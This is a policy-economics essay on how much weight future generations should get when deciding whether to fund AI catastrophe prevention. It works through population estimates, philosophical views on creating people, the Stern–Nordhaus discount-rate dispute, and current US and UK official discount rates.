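Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold*, estimates the number of future people on the assumption that humanity never leaves Earth. Judging by how long our species has survived, its natural risk of extinction is probably below 1 in 87,000 a year, and mammal species typically last between one and ten million years. Newberry assumes humanity will last a million years. The UN was then projecting 11 billion people by 2100, and Newberry assumes 11 billion lives in every later century, which gives a little over 100 trillion. Newberry considers this conservative, even allowing for human-made dangers.

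If 100 trillion future people each live for 80 years, they will have 25,000 times as many life-years as the eight billion people alive today have left. At a 1% weight, future people count for 250 times as much as people alive today, so the multiplier for both groups together is 251 and the break-even probability is about 1 in 30,000. The weight would have to be as low as 1 in 25,000 for all future people together to count only as much as people alive today.

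| Future people counted | Multiplier at half weight | At a tenth | At a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years in the next 100 years | 1.75 | 1.15 | 1.015 |
| Life-years in the next 1,000 years | 13 | 3.4 | 1.24 |
| 100 trillion lives | 12,501 | 2,501 | 251 |
| $10^{18}$ lives | 125 million | 25 million | 2.5 million |

The last row uses what Greaves and MacAskill call their low estimate. That estimate follows from a one-in-a-billion chance that biological humans fill the solar system, even with no chance of anything larger.

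A fixed weight leaves the total proportional to the number of people, so it gives an intermediate answer only when combined with something that limits the total, such as a horizon, a cap or a weight that also falls with time. For example, half weight combined with a 1% yearly discount rate gives a multiplier of 2.1.

The future might also be short. If only 30 billion more people are ever born and each lives for 80 years, half weight gives a multiplier of 4.75. For someone who thinks there is a 1% chance of Newberry's 100 trillion lives, and otherwise no future at all, a 1% weight gives 3.5, about the same as a century horizon that counts whole lives. But they have to be extremely confident that people won't settle space. Newberry puts the solar system's potential at around $10^{27}$ lives, and even a one-in-a-million chance of that gives a multiplier of 2.5 billion at a 1% weight.

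In *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, Beckstead (2013) argues that views on which "extra" people count for less can't plausibly rebut the claim that the far future matters most. For fixed weights of 1% or more, the arithmetic alone is almost enough to support that conclusion.

### Whether never being born is a smaller loss

The philosopher Jeff McMahan makes a case for a reduced weight in *Causing People to Exist and Saving People's Lives* (2013). He thinks coming into existence can be *good* for someone whose life is worth living, but not *better* for them than never existing, because if they had never existed, there would have been nobody to be worse off. He calls this a noncomparative benefit. Extending somebody's life is a comparative benefit, since that person would otherwise have been worse off.

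McMahan compares three ways of adding 20 years of good life to the world:

- **Replacement:** a person who will live to 80 is born instead of a different person who would have lived to 60.
- **Future rescue:** somebody who will be born in any case lives to 80 rather than 60.
- **Present rescue:** somebody alive now lives to 80 rather than 60.

It seems plausible that replacement is as good as future rescue, and that future rescue is as good as present rescue. Replacement should then be as good as present rescue, but many people would think it better to help the living person, so we must reject at least one of these judgements.

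McMahan suggests that it may be the first, and asks what the people affected could truthfully think afterwards. If we choose replacement over future rescue, somebody dies at 60 knowing that he could have lived another 20 years without making anyone who would then have existed worse off. If we choose future rescue, nobody is left with that bitter thought. This suggests that noncomparative benefits count for less, and even a slight discount removes the contradiction.

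The argument doesn't determine how large the discount should be, but a very large one raises a problem. Most people agree that we have reason not to create someone whose life would be full of suffering, and every life contains some suffering. McMahan points out that if the bad parts of a new life count and the good parts don't, having children would generally be bad unless other people benefited enough to make up for it.

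A very small weight has almost the same problem. Suppose an ordinary life contains ten units of good for each unit of bad. If the bad counts in full, a future life counts as a gain only when the good has a weight above 10%. At a weight of 1%, each future life-year would count as a loss about a tenth as large as the gain from a present one. With 100 trillion future lives, the multiplier would be roughly minus 2,500, and preventing extinction would count as harmful.

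Applying the 1% to a life's overall value, good minus bad, avoids this, but then preventing a future life of torment also gets 1% of the importance it would have for somebody alive today. In the *Journal of Controversial Ideas*, McMahan defends a more moderate position, that there is a reason to create well-off people but it is weaker than the reason not to create people who would be equally badly off. Such a position supports a weight of a half more easily than a weight of a hundredth.

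Parfit (2017), in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, calls the idea that being created is a real but lesser benefit the Two-Tier View, and rejects it. His main objection uses three possible outcomes, with the ages to which people live:

| Outcome | Tom | Dick | Harry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 80 | never exists |
| B | 80 | never exists | 60 |
| C | never exists | 60 | 80 |

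Going from A to B gives Tom 20 more years. It also replaces Dick's 80-year life with Harry's 60-year life, but that loss of 20 years concerns who gets created, so it counts for less than Tom's gain, and B is better than A. By the same reasoning, C is better than B, and A is better than C. The ranking is circular for every weight below 1, so choosing a different fraction doesn't help. Parfit concludes that the three outcomes are equally good, and that being created counts in full.

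The break-even calculation avoids the circular ranking because it gives people alive today full weight and everyone else the reduced weight, whichever outcomes are compared. If Tom, Dick and Harry are all unborn, they all get the same weight, and A, B and C come out equal. However, this rule also discounts people who will be born in any case, which McMahan's argument gives no reason to do. The rule is a form of partiality towards the living and needs its own defence.

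Most people think it better for Tom to live to 80 than for Tom and Dick to live to 40 each. This is one of the judgements that seem to support a reduced weight, and the Two-Tier View explains it by giving Dick's 40 years less weight. Parfit also offers another explanation. He holds that Dick's years would be just as good for Dick as the extra years would be for Tom, but that it is better for the same total benefit to go to fewer people, because each of them then gets more. His Wide Dual Principle therefore counts both the total benefit to people and the benefit to each person. If later generations live at least as well as we do, survival is better than extinction on both counts, so this explanation does not support discounting them.

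These arguments are about which outcomes are better, but Parfit is more permissive about what we should do. He finds it fairly plausible that we ought to give some benefits to people who exist now rather than larger benefits to future people, even though the result is worse overall. He compares this to how we ought to save our own child rather than several strangers. A government could adopt a reduced weight on that basis. Parfit warns, however, that if every generation acted this way, we and our successors "might together wreck the Earth".

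### Splitting belief between moral views

Suppose someone is 90% sure that the absence of future people is no loss and 10% sure that future people count in full. Averaging the two views by their probabilities gives future people a weight of a tenth. With 100 trillion future lives, the multiplier is then 2,501 and the break-even probability is about 1 in 300,000. This result is hardly a compromise, because it depends almost entirely on the view that the person thinks is probably wrong.

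That calculation assumes that a living person's life matters equally on both views. One could assume instead that extinction is equally bad on both, so that neither view gets more say merely because it involves larger numbers. The programme's cost to living people then matters 25,001 times less on the view that counts everyone. Working this through amounts to averaging the break-even probabilities instead of the multipliers:

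$$0.9 \times 0.83\% + 0.1 \times 0.00003\% = 0.75\%$$

That corresponds to a multiplier of 1.11. So the same moral uncertainty gives either 1.11 or 2,501, depending on how we translate between the two views, and nothing in either view determines which translation is correct.

Acting on whichever view seems more likely avoids the translation problem, but the multiplier then jumps from 1 to 25,001 as confidence in the second view passes 50%. Giving each view a share of the budget equal to its probability avoids this jump. With 10% confidence in counting everyone, a tenth of the money would be spent according to that view, however large the future might be. But this method only divides a budget and doesn't produce a break-even probability.

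Averaging multipliers also lets a moral view with infinite stakes determine the result, even for someone who gives the view only a one-in-a-trillion chance of being true. Beckstead uses the name fanaticism for the claim that any chance of an infinitely good outcome, however small, is better than any chance of a finitely good one. He finds that denying this claim conflicts with other principles that seem very obvious, and he has no solution to the paradox.

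### Counting large populations for less than their size

On a third kind of view, a population of 80 billion is better than one of 8 billion, but less than ten times better. Growiec and Prettner include this in their model of discounting by raising the population to a power. If $N_t$ people are alive in year $t$ and each has welfare $u_t$, that year contributes

$$N_t^{\,k}\,u_t$$

where $k$ lies between 0 and 1. (They write the exponent as $\theta$, a letter they use for something else in *The Economics of p(doom)*.) With $k = 1$ the year counts by its total welfare, and with $k = 0$ it counts only by its average. With $k = 0.5$, a hundredfold larger population counts ten times as much.

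The exponent can make a large difference if the population changes a lot. At a 1% yearly rate, a hundredfold population increase after 300 years raises the multiplier from 3.2 to 19 with $k = 1$, but only to 4.6 with $k = 0.5$, and leaves it at 3.2 with $k = 0$.

But Growiec and Prettner show that the exponent has no effect if the population is constant. It reduces the importance of having many people alive at once, but not of how long humanity lasts. A steady population that survives for a million years gives a multiplier of about 25,000 even if only average welfare counts, because each year still adds to the total.

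The exponent has the opposite effect in a shrinking population. For the population that shrinks by 0.5% a year, the multiplier at a 1% rate rises from 2.3 to about 3 if we count average welfare instead of total welfare. So if the world's population falls after its peak, someone who cares about average welfare may have to give future people more weight than someone who cares about the total.

To make duration count for less as well, we could apply the exponent to everyone who ever lives. According to Newberry, about 100 billion people have lived so far. If value rises with the square root of the number of lives, and each living person has half a life left, then another 100 trillion lives give a multiplier of about 1,500 instead of 25,000.

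Even that reduction might not hold. Tarsney and Thomas argue in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* that views of this kind can behave like simple addition when enough other lives exist. If there are no other lives, the square-root rule values the first 100 lives at 10 units and the next 300 at another 10. If a million lives already exist, the first 100 added are worth 0.05 and the next 300 are worth 0.15, which is three times as much, as under simple addition. So the multiplier could return to something near 25,000 if animals count or if the universe contains a great deal of other life, though it seems odd for a safety budget to depend on how much life exists elsewhere.

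A strict upper limit on value would bound the total, but Beckstead points out that it means giving up what he calls Period Independence, the principle that the value of what happens in one era doesn't depend on what happened in others. If an ancient civilisation had already produced most of the value the limit allows, our own extinction would hardly matter.

Growiec and Prettner also try weighting later generations by their genes. A person's genome is lost at death, and a newborn carries only about half of it. If the weight halves with every 30-year generation, it falls by 2.3% a year, which gives a multiplier of 1.8 and a break-even probability of 0.45%. Unlike a fixed weight, this declining weight bounds the total.

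The biology is questionable, though. In a population of constant size, each couple has two children on average, and each child carries half of each parent's genes. A parent's genes therefore spread more thinly among later descendants, but the number of copies doesn't shrink. Growiec and Prettner get a declining weight because they match one birth to each death and count that birth as half a genome. This leaves out the half that each parent passes on through the other child, and including it removes the discount.

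### What citizens would pay for posterity

The last approach sets aside how much future people matter and asks how much present people are prepared to spend on them. Shulman and Thornley call this altruistic willingness to pay. They have in mind goods that do little for people alive today, especially refuges where a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. If Americans would contribute an average of $5 a year each, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year on such things. (The $5 is an illustration, not a survey result.)

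Counting people's moral commitments in this way has American precedents. The Department of Justice counted what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. In 1989 a federal court rejected an Interior Department method for valuing environmental damage because it ignored the value people place on wilderness they may never visit.

One objection is that people care about the costs others bear as well as the benefits others receive, so counting only the benefits would lead everyone to pay too much. Shulman and Thornley reply that this doesn't apply here, because future generations won't be paying for the refuges. Another objection is that charities could fund the refuges instead. But some people will contribute only if they know that others are contributing too, and a government can guarantee that.

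In effect, this is a weight with a cap. The $5 doesn't grow when somebody discovers that the future could hold a thousand times as many people, so it can't lead to the extreme sacrifices that full longtermist weighting would require. It also works differently from a multiplier, because it adds a fixed sum to the benefits. If each American contributes $A$ dollars a year towards the running example, which costs $860 a head, the programme's other benefits need to cover only the rest:

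$$p^{*} = 0.83\% \times \frac{860 - A}{860}$$

When $A$ is $5, the break-even probability falls by about 0.005 percentage points, equivalent to a multiplier of 1.006. To have the same effect as giving future people half weight over a century, $A$ would have to be about $370 a year for every American.

The same $5 could be enough on its own to justify a cheap programme. The $10 billion that Shulman and Thornley suggest for AI safety over a decade comes to about $3 per American per year, so if people would put their $5 towards that instead of refuges, it would cover the cost. But they presumably wouldn't pay $5 to reduce a risk they thought was negligible. The amount they would pay must depend on the probability of catastrophe and on how much the programme reduces it, and we can't infer how from a single figure of $5.

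## The Stern–Nordhaus dispute and what carries over to AI

The yearly rates of 0.1% and 1.5%, which give multipliers of about 26 and 2.4, come from an argument over climate policy. In 2006 the Stern Review, led by the economist Nicholas Stern for the British government, called for fast cuts in greenhouse gas emissions at a cost of about 1% of GDP a year. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist whose own models favoured a slower start, replied that this conclusion depended on an unusually low discount rate. Either man's rate can be used in the multiplier formula, but much of their argument was not about how much future people count.

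### The Ramsey rule

Both sides used a rule that goes back to Frank Ramsey's 1928 paper on saving:

$$i = \rho + \eta g$$

Here $i$ is the social discount rate, which applies to costs and benefits measured in money, $\rho$ is the pure rate of time preference, and $g$ is the yearly growth of consumption per head. The elasticity of marginal utility, $\eta$, measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. A dollar does half as much good for someone with twice the income if $\eta$ is 1, and a quarter as much if $\eta$ is 2. At 2% growth, incomes double in 35 years, so even someone with no pure time preference would value a dollar of benefit 35 years from now at only 50 cents today if $\eta$ is 1, or 25 cents if $\eta$ is 2.

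| | $\rho$ | $\eta$ | $g$ | $i$ | Value today of $1,000 in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern Review | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $247 |
| Nordhaus in 2007 | 1.5% | 2 | about 2% | about 5.5% | $4 |

Stern's and Nordhaus's social discount rates differ by 4.1 percentage points. Pure time preference accounts for 1.4 points, and the growth term accounts for the other 2.7, about two-thirds of the gap.

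Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, reduces the dispute to whether we should give up 1% of GDP now to prevent damage worth 5% of GDP a century from now. Even if everyone agrees about the climate, the answer depends on the discount rate. With Stern's numbers, each dollar spent returns $4.50. With a pure rate of 2%, an $\eta$ of 2 and growth of 2%, values Weitzman guesses most economists would find decent, each dollar returns about ten cents.

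### The carbon prices

The two sides' estimates of what a tonne of carbon should cost were correspondingly far apart. The Stern Review put the damage from emitting one more tonne at around $312, according to Dietz, Hope and Ranger (2007), in *Some economics of 'dangerous' climate change*. Dasgupta (2006), in *Accounting for well-being*, gives Nordhaus's figure at the time as about $13. Nordhaus was then using a pure rate that started at 3% and fell to about 1% over 300 years. When he put Stern's 0.1% into the same model, the price rose to about $150, and a more alarming worst case raised it to $400. (These are prices per tonne of carbon. A tonne of carbon makes about 3.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so Stern's $312 is about $85 per tonne of CO₂.)

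Nordhaus's 2007 review of the Stern Review in the *Journal of Economic Literature* used the lower pure rate of 1.5% with an $\eta$ of 2, which gave a carbon price of about $35 a tonne for 2015. Using Stern's values for both parameters raised that price roughly tenfold. Nordhaus then kept Stern's pure rate of 0.1% but raised $\eta$ to 3, so that the model again matched market interest rates, and the price fell back to almost exactly its original level. In climate policy, then, one can hold that future people count equally and still recommend Nordhaus's slow start.

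### Ethical judgement against observed behaviour

The Stern Review defended 0.1% on the ethical principle that dates don't matter, allowing only for the chance that later people would never exist.

Nordhaus thought the numbers should reproduce what people actually do when they save and invest. Weitzman agrees, calling Stern's approach paternalistic and arguing that economists are supposed to know the difference between their own preferences and everyone else's. Few people behave as though their pure rate were near zero and their $\eta$ were 1. In a simple economy where investment returns a rate $i$, the share of income that people ought to save is

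$$\frac{i-\rho}{\eta\, i}$$

With Stern's values and a 4% return, the implied saving rate is 97.5%. Dasgupta calls that figure patently absurd, noting that the UK was saving about 15%.

The example overstates how much saving Stern's values require, because all growth in it comes from saving. If technology would make later generations richer anyway, there is less reason to save for them. In a standard growth model with technical progress, where capital earns 30% of income as it does in Nordhaus's model, Stern's values call for saving just under 30% of income. That is still about twice the British saving rate at the time, but it isn't absurd.

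Dasgupta, often counted among Stern's critics, has "little problem" with the 0.1% but objects to the $\eta$ of 1. He argues that this value shows little concern about inequality and requires the present generation to make large sacrifices for people who will probably be much better off. He doesn't claim that a higher $\eta$ would always reduce climate spending. It gives less weight to gains for the rich but more to the possibility that warming leaves people poor, and only further modelling could show which effect is larger.

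Market rates don't settle the matter either, because there are several. Weitzman puts the return on safe government bonds at about 1% and the return on shares at about 7%. Which rate applies depends on whether the benefits of climate policy rise and fall with the rest of the economy, and nobody has measured that. Weitzman calculates that explaining both returns at once would require a pure rate of about 151% a year and an $\eta$ of about 150. These values are unusable for policy, and he offers them as a reason to doubt the standard theory.

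In *Reflections on the Stern Review (1)* (2007), Dietz, Hope and colleagues from Stern's team write that their case rested on physical effects such as floods, crop failures and rising seas, and that the economic model was a supplement. They would pay about 1% of GDP to avoid most of those effects, and they estimate that stabilising greenhouse gases in their target range would remove more than 90% of the cost of climate change. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2007), a final rejoinder, lists Dasgupta, Nordhaus and Weitzman among the critics it says misunderstood what such models are for. That may be fair, but it is hard to explain why 1% of GDP is a reasonable price and 5% is not without giving some weight to later people.

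### Where Nordhaus's model stands now

Nordhaus's DICE model has moved towards Stern's position. In a draft of its latest revision, *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon*, Barrage and Nordhaus (2023) cut the pure rate from 1.5% to 1% and raised $\eta$ from 1.45 to 1.5. The average social discount rate for 2020 to 2100 fell from 4.2% to 3.9%. They also nearly doubled their estimate of climate damage, to 3.1% of world output at 3°C of warming, and reported a major increase in the cost they assign to each tonne of emissions. The published version, Barrage and Nordhaus (2024), *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, revised the model further to include risks that investors can't diversify away, so the draft's 1% is best treated as provisional.

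Other researchers have moved in the same direction. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* estimates the cost at $185 per tonne of CO₂, using a near-term discount rate of 2%. That is 3.6 times the $51 the US government was then using and about twice Stern's figure before adjusting for inflation.

Barrage and Nordhaus say they cut the pure rate for a practical reason, to match a fall in market interest rates. For AI risk, the same cut would raise the multiplier from 2.4 to 3.2 and lower the break-even probability in the running example from 0.35% to 0.26%. It seems odd for people born in the next century to matter more because interest rates fell. Barrage and Nordhaus would probably not defend that conclusion, since they say they are not arguing that the outcomes in their model are socially desirable.

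### The two rates applied to AI risk

The running example breaks even at a probability of 0.032% with Stern's rate of 0.1%, and at 0.35%, about eleven times as high, with Nordhaus's rate of 1.5%. The choice of rate changes the decision only for people whose estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe falls between these two thresholds. Someone who puts that chance at 1% should fund the programme with either rate, and someone who puts it at 0.01% should reject it with either.

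Dasgupta disagreed with Stern about $\eta$ but would discount future welfare at the same 0.1% rate, so citing him as an opponent of low discount rates for AI risk misapplies his objection.

Market evidence also has much less to contribute than it did for climate. Weitzman points out that different pairs of values produce the same 6% social discount rate when growth is 2%:

| Pure rate | $\eta$ | Social discount rate | Multiplier for extinction |
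|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | 6% | 2.0 |
| 1% | 2.5 | 6% | 3.2 |
| 0% | 3 | 6% | no upper limit |

In a steadily growing economy, all three discount future money identically, so we can't tell from an interest rate of 6% which is right. This hardly matters for climate damage, but for extinction it leaves the multiplier anywhere from 2 to infinity. Even if economists agreed completely about interest rates, they would therefore learn almost nothing from them about the break-even probability of an AI catastrophe.

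Dietz, Hope and colleagues say that the model behind the Stern Review combined Stern's rate with a forecast of 21.5 billion people in 2200, more than twice the peak the UN now expects. If the population rose steadily to that level and stayed there, the multiplier would be about 63 at 0.1% and 3.8 at 1.5%. The ratio between the two multipliers would therefore grow from eleven to about seventeen.

### What doesn't carry over

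Climate damage falls mainly on people who will live decades or centuries from now, so a high enough discount rate can make almost any amount of it negligible. In Weitzman's example, raising Stern's pure rate to 10% cuts the return on each dollar from $4.50 to about two hundredths of a cent.

An AI catastrophe within the next few years would kill people who are alive today, and their lives keep their full value whatever rate we choose for later generations. At a pure rate of 10%, the multiplier is still 1.14 and the running example breaks even at 0.73%. However high the rate, the break-even probability never exceeds the present-generation estimate of 0.83%. A critic who thinks Stern's rate is far too low can dismiss much of the case for immediate action on climate on that ground, but to dismiss AI safety spending he has to argue that the catastrophe is unlikely or that the money wouldn't help.

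This protection weakens the further away the danger is. In the constant population, people alive today would have only 5.6 years of life left per head after fifty years, compared with about 31 after ten. A programme against a catastrophe fifty years from now would therefore be worth less than a fifth as much to them, and its present-generation break-even would be about 4.5% before discounting for the longer wait. Almost everyone who would die in a catastrophe in the next century hasn't been born, so the argument looks like the climate one again.

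The growth term doesn't belong in the multiplier, because it concerns the value of extra dollars to richer people, not whether anyone exists. DICE cannot represent extinction. Its population is an outside input that approaches 10.8 billion regardless of warming, and even 6°C of warming destroys only 12.5% of output.

Mistakenly leaving the growth term in can erase nearly all of the disagreement between Stern and Nordhaus. Suppose an analyst who agrees with Stern applies Stern's social discount rate, 1.4%, to future life-years. The multiplier is then 2.5, almost exactly what Nordhaus's *pure* rate gives. The growth term still applies to the programme's costs, because those are money, but over ten years the choice between 1.4% and 5.5% changes their present value by less than a fifth.

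Weitzman suggested getting past the dispute by treating climate spending mainly as insurance against a small chance of ruin. He argued that the debate over discounting had drawn attention to the middle of the range of outcomes when the worst ones mattered most. Scientific assessments at the time implied roughly a 3% chance of more than 6°C of warming within a century. His approach carries over to AI better than either side's discount rate, because the argument about AI is already about a single terrible outcome.

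Weitzman's mathematics carries over less well to AI. He shows that when we have to estimate the chance of disaster from limited experience, the expected value of a guaranteed extra unit of future consumption can be infinite. The result depends on people surviving with almost nothing, so that a little more consumption is immensely valuable to them. If AI kills people, extra consumption is of no use to them, and the value of a statistical life puts a finite figure on what they lose. Weitzman also recommends increasing emission cuts steadily while paying for early-warning systems, with the option of much more drastic action in ten or twenty years if the signs are bad. Someone who expects the danger from AI to arrive within ten years can't wait that long to decide.

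### Extinction risk inside the discount rate

Stern's 0.1% was an allowance for the yearly chance of human extinction, which compounds to about 9.5% over a century. This is fairly harmless in a study of climate policy, where the analyst can treat the chance of extinction as fixed, but a programme to prevent extinction changes that chance.

Whether 0.1% is still the right rate depends on which risks it covers. Toby Ord's estimate for AI alone is 10% over the next century, slightly more than Stern's whole allowance. Suppose nearly all of the 0.1% is AI risk, and that this risk is a single dangerous transition which humanity either survives or doesn't. Then only the background risk that remains afterwards belongs in the discount rate. If that were just the natural risk of extinction, which Newberry's evidence puts below 1 in 87,000 a year, the multiplier would be about 2,200 or more and the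 running example would break even at about 1 in 260,000.

Now suppose that AI stays dangerous indefinitely, with a 0.1% chance of extinction every year. A ten-year programme does not reduce the danger in later years, so the multiplier of 26 is about right. Stern's ethical position is the same in both cases, but the multiplier differs by a factor of about 85 depending on whether the danger passes. Using a single rate of 0.1% obscures this factual question.

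Nordhaus's rate is high enough that a 0.1% extinction risk hardly affects the multiplier, so his figure of 2.4 barely changes when applied to AI. Stern's figure of 26 is provisional and could easily rise into the thousands.

### The Paradox of Doom

Growiec and Prettner argue that putting extinction risk into the discount rate has a perverse result. Births can offset ordinary deaths in a family's discounting, but nothing offsets extinction. People who come to believe that extinction is more likely would therefore care less about the future and be less willing to pay for later benefits, including the prevention of extinction. The danger would then stay high or grow, making people even more impatient.

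They allow one exception. People who believe that a measure will lower the risk can approve it and lower their estimate of the risk at the same time. This exception is broad, since nobody would propose a prevention programme that they expected to fail. But the paradox remains in some cases, which we can identify with some arithmetic.

At a constant yearly extinction risk of 0.1%, humanity lasts 1,000 years on average, and at 1% it lasts 100. The table shows how many life-years per head three programmes would each add at these risk levels, assuming a constant population and no pure time preference.

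| What the programme does | At a yearly risk of 0.1% | At a yearly risk of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts the yearly risk by 0.01 percentage points, permanently | 111 | 1.0 |
| Cuts the yearly risk by a tenth, permanently | 111 | 11 |
| Cuts the yearly risk by a tenth, for ten years | 1.0 | 0.96 |

The paradox is strongest in the top row, where the same reduction is worth about 110 times less in the more dangerous world because something else will probably kill everyone soon anyway. A permanent proportional cut is also worth ten times less in that world.

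That second result matters only if society pays for the permanent cut once, at the start. If society has to pay 1% of GDP every year for as long as humanity lasts, the payments also end ten times sooner in the dangerous world. Each year's worth of GDP that society spends then buys ten years of life per person in both worlds, so people have the same reason to pay.

A tenfold increase in risk barely changes the value of the temporary programme in the bottom row, the running example, because the programme prevents ten times as many extinctions but each would have destroyed a future a tenth as long. An extra year of life for everybody is worth about three years of GDP, and the programme costs a tenth of a year's GDP. So even if the danger never ends, a higher estimate of the risk doesn't make prevention less worthwhile.

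The paradox reverses when the danger is temporary, as it is in many arguments about AI. If one dangerous transition is followed by a background risk of 0.1% a year, removing a tenth of the transition's extinction risk adds one year of life per head when that risk is 1% and ten years when it is 10%, so the programme is ten times as valuable at the higher estimate. Jones's model also has a single moment of danger, which is why optimal spending in it rises with the initial risk.

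Growiec and Prettner also offer the paradox as a reason societies spend so little on preventing catastrophes. In their model, people respond to the risk they believe in, whatever the true risk. But they observe that governments act as if the risk of extinction were roughly zero, and a risk people don't believe in can't make them impatient. Even if people did believe in the risk, the effect would be small, since adding 0.1 percentage points to the usual macroeconomic rate of about 5% lowers the value of a benefit thirty years away by about 3%.

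## Applying official government discount rates

The British and American governments set discount rates centrally, so a civil servant assessing an AI safety programme can't choose between Stern's rate and Nordhaus's. The governments' standard rates now run from 3% to 7%. These rates are reasonable for comparing money spent today with lives saved in ten years, and over that delay the choice among them changes the break-even probability by less than a factor of two. However, they are unsuitable for valuing everyone who would live after the catastrophe.

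### The American rates

American agencies analyse regulations under Circular A-4, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in 2003. They calculate a rule's net benefits at discount rates of 3% and 7%. The 3% rate reflects what long-term government bonds had paid after inflation, and the 7% rate reflects the average pre-tax return on private investment.

If a rule has important effects on later generations, the circular says agencies may add a third calculation at a lower but positive rate, and it mentions estimates of 1% to 3%. One reason it gives is that future citizens can't take part in today's decisions. It also says that a government that treated all generations equally should still discount *money*, because later generations will probably be richer and an extra dollar will matter less to them.

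In November 2023 the Biden administration lowered the discount rate to 2%, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Revisions to Circular A-4*. Xie reports in *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* that the draft had proposed 1.7%. Officials call this rate the "social rate of time preference". It applies to money and is easily confused with the pure rate of time preference.

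In January 2025 President Trump's Executive Order 14192 revoked the 2023 circular, which had set the 2% rate, and reinstated the 2003 one, so the rates for regulation are again 3% and 7%. The Environmental Protection Agency then changed the rate it tells its staff to use, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*.

Safety research is spending, though, which a different document, Circular A-94, covers. In April 2026 the engineering consultancy Michael Baker International (2026) told applicants for federal disaster-resilience grants that the rate for their analyses had returned to 7%. Lower official rates exist, but the Office of Management and Budget's *Discount Rates for Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Federal Programs* (2026) rules out using them for regulatory analysis or for cost-benefit analysis of public investment. Both circulars are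 instructions to the executive branch, so Congress can fund AI safety without consulting either.

### The British rates

Britain cut its standard discount rate from 3.5% to 3% this autumn. The Treasury announced the plan in September as a way to boost investment, according to Reuters' *Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment* (2026). It updated its manual, *The Green Book* (2013), with the change on 28 October 2026, according to the manual's page. Departments have to follow the manual when they propose significant public spending, and it also covers regulation.

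The old 3.5% had three parts: 0.5% for pure time preference, 2% for expected growth in consumption (with an elasticity of 1), and 1% for catastrophic risk. The new rate comes from a review that the Treasury commissioned. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, kept pure time preference at 0.5%, lowered expected growth to 1.5% and raised the elasticity to 1.25. They also subtracted 0.5% because severe slumps make it more valuable to have something in reserve:

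$$0.5\% + 1.25 \times 1.5\% - 0.5\% = 1.875\%$$

They rounded this up to 2% after comparing it with bond yields, a survey and international guidelines. Then they added 1 percentage point because the benefits of most public projects rise and fall with the economy.

For benefits more than 30 years away, the rate steps down:

| Years from now | Old standard rate | Proposed standard rate | Proposed "social insurance" rate |
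|---|---|---|---|
| 0–30 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 31–75 | 3.0% | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| 76–125 | 2.5% | 2.25% | 0.75% |
| Later | 2.0%, falling to 1.0% | separate welfare analysis | separate welfare analysis |

The last two columns show what Freeman and Groom recommended. Ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, according to the University of York (2026), so their adoption of the 3% headline rate doesn't mean they adopted the rest of the schedule.

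Before the review, health had its own discount rate of 1.5%, which left out the growth term. Departments also had to rerun very long-term appraisals with pure time preference set to zero, which lowered the short-term rate to 3%. Freeman and Groom proposed dropping both practices. For projects that affect later generations, they proposed that departments publish the undiscounted costs and benefits over time, so that people could discuss fairness separately.

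Germany's Federal Environment Agency handled later generations differently in its 2020 guidance on environmental costs. It recommended a *pure* rate of 1%, which put the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide at €195, and also published the figure for a pure rate of zero, €680. The guidance was advice and didn't set a rate for all federal spending. But an official who wanted a multiplier for extinction could use these rates directly, because they apply to welfare. In a constant population, 1% gives a multiplier of 3.2, and zero gives one with no upper limit unless something else limits the future.

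### Discounting the wait

Shulman and Thornley's package costs $400 billion now and delivers its benefit in ten years. Before discounting, a cut of 0.1 percentage points in the risk is worth $1.27 trillion to Americans, so the package would pay for itself with a cut of 0.0315 points. At a discount rate $i$, the required cut is

$$0.0315 \times (1+i)^{10}$$

If the package removes the same share of the risk whatever the level of risk, this can also be turned into a break-even probability for the decade:

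| Discount rate | Required cut in risk, percentage points | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 0.062 | 1.1% |
| 3% | 0.042 | 0.78% |
| 2% | 0.038 | 0.71% |

(These figures include children born during the decade. For people alive today alone, the required cut at 7% is 0.077 points and the break-even probability is 1.4%.)

The package is mostly public spending, so an American agency would assess it at 7%. For a regulation with the same costs and benefits, the agency would have to report results at both 3% and 7%. The package would pass at only one of these rates if it cut the risk by between 0.042 and 0.062 points, but it passes at both under Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumption of 0.1 points. With less cautious inputs, Shulman and Thornley find that benefits are more than 20 times the cost, about twelve times the ratio in their cautious case. Assuming a cut of 0.5 points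 raises the ratio by a factor of five, using a higher value of life raises it by a factor of 1.7, and lowering the rate from 7% to 3% raises it by a factor of only about 1.5.

The effect is small because ten years is a short wait. Moving from a 7% to a 2% discount rate reduces the required cut by a factor of 1.1 for a danger two years away, 1.6 for one ten years away, and 11 for one fifty years away. If the spending and the protection were both spread evenly over the decade, instead of coming at opposite ends of it, discounting would cancel out and the required cut would be 0.0315 points at every rate.

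A programme against AI catastrophe might qualify for the proposed social insurance rate. Freeman and Groom intend this rate for projects that protect society against severe shocks, such as pandemic preparedness and preventing the largest terrorist attacks, and AI safety seems similar. But they justify the low rate by arguing that help is worth more when people are poor, which fits a disaster with impoverished survivors better than one with no survivors. The choice of rate makes little difference here, because over ten years a rate of 1.5% instead of 3% lowers the required cut only from 0.042 points to 0.037.

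The running example already allows for a ten-year wait, so it shouldn't get a further discount.

### Discounting the people who come afterwards

Suppose an analyst takes an official rate and puts it into the multiplier formula as though it were a rate on welfare. With a constant population, the results are:

| Rate used | Where it comes from | Multiplier | Break-even probability in the running example |
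|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | US, higher rate | 1.2 | 0.69% |
| 3.5% | UK until October 2026 | 1.5 | 0.55% |
| 3% | US, lower rate; UK now | 1.6 | 0.52% |
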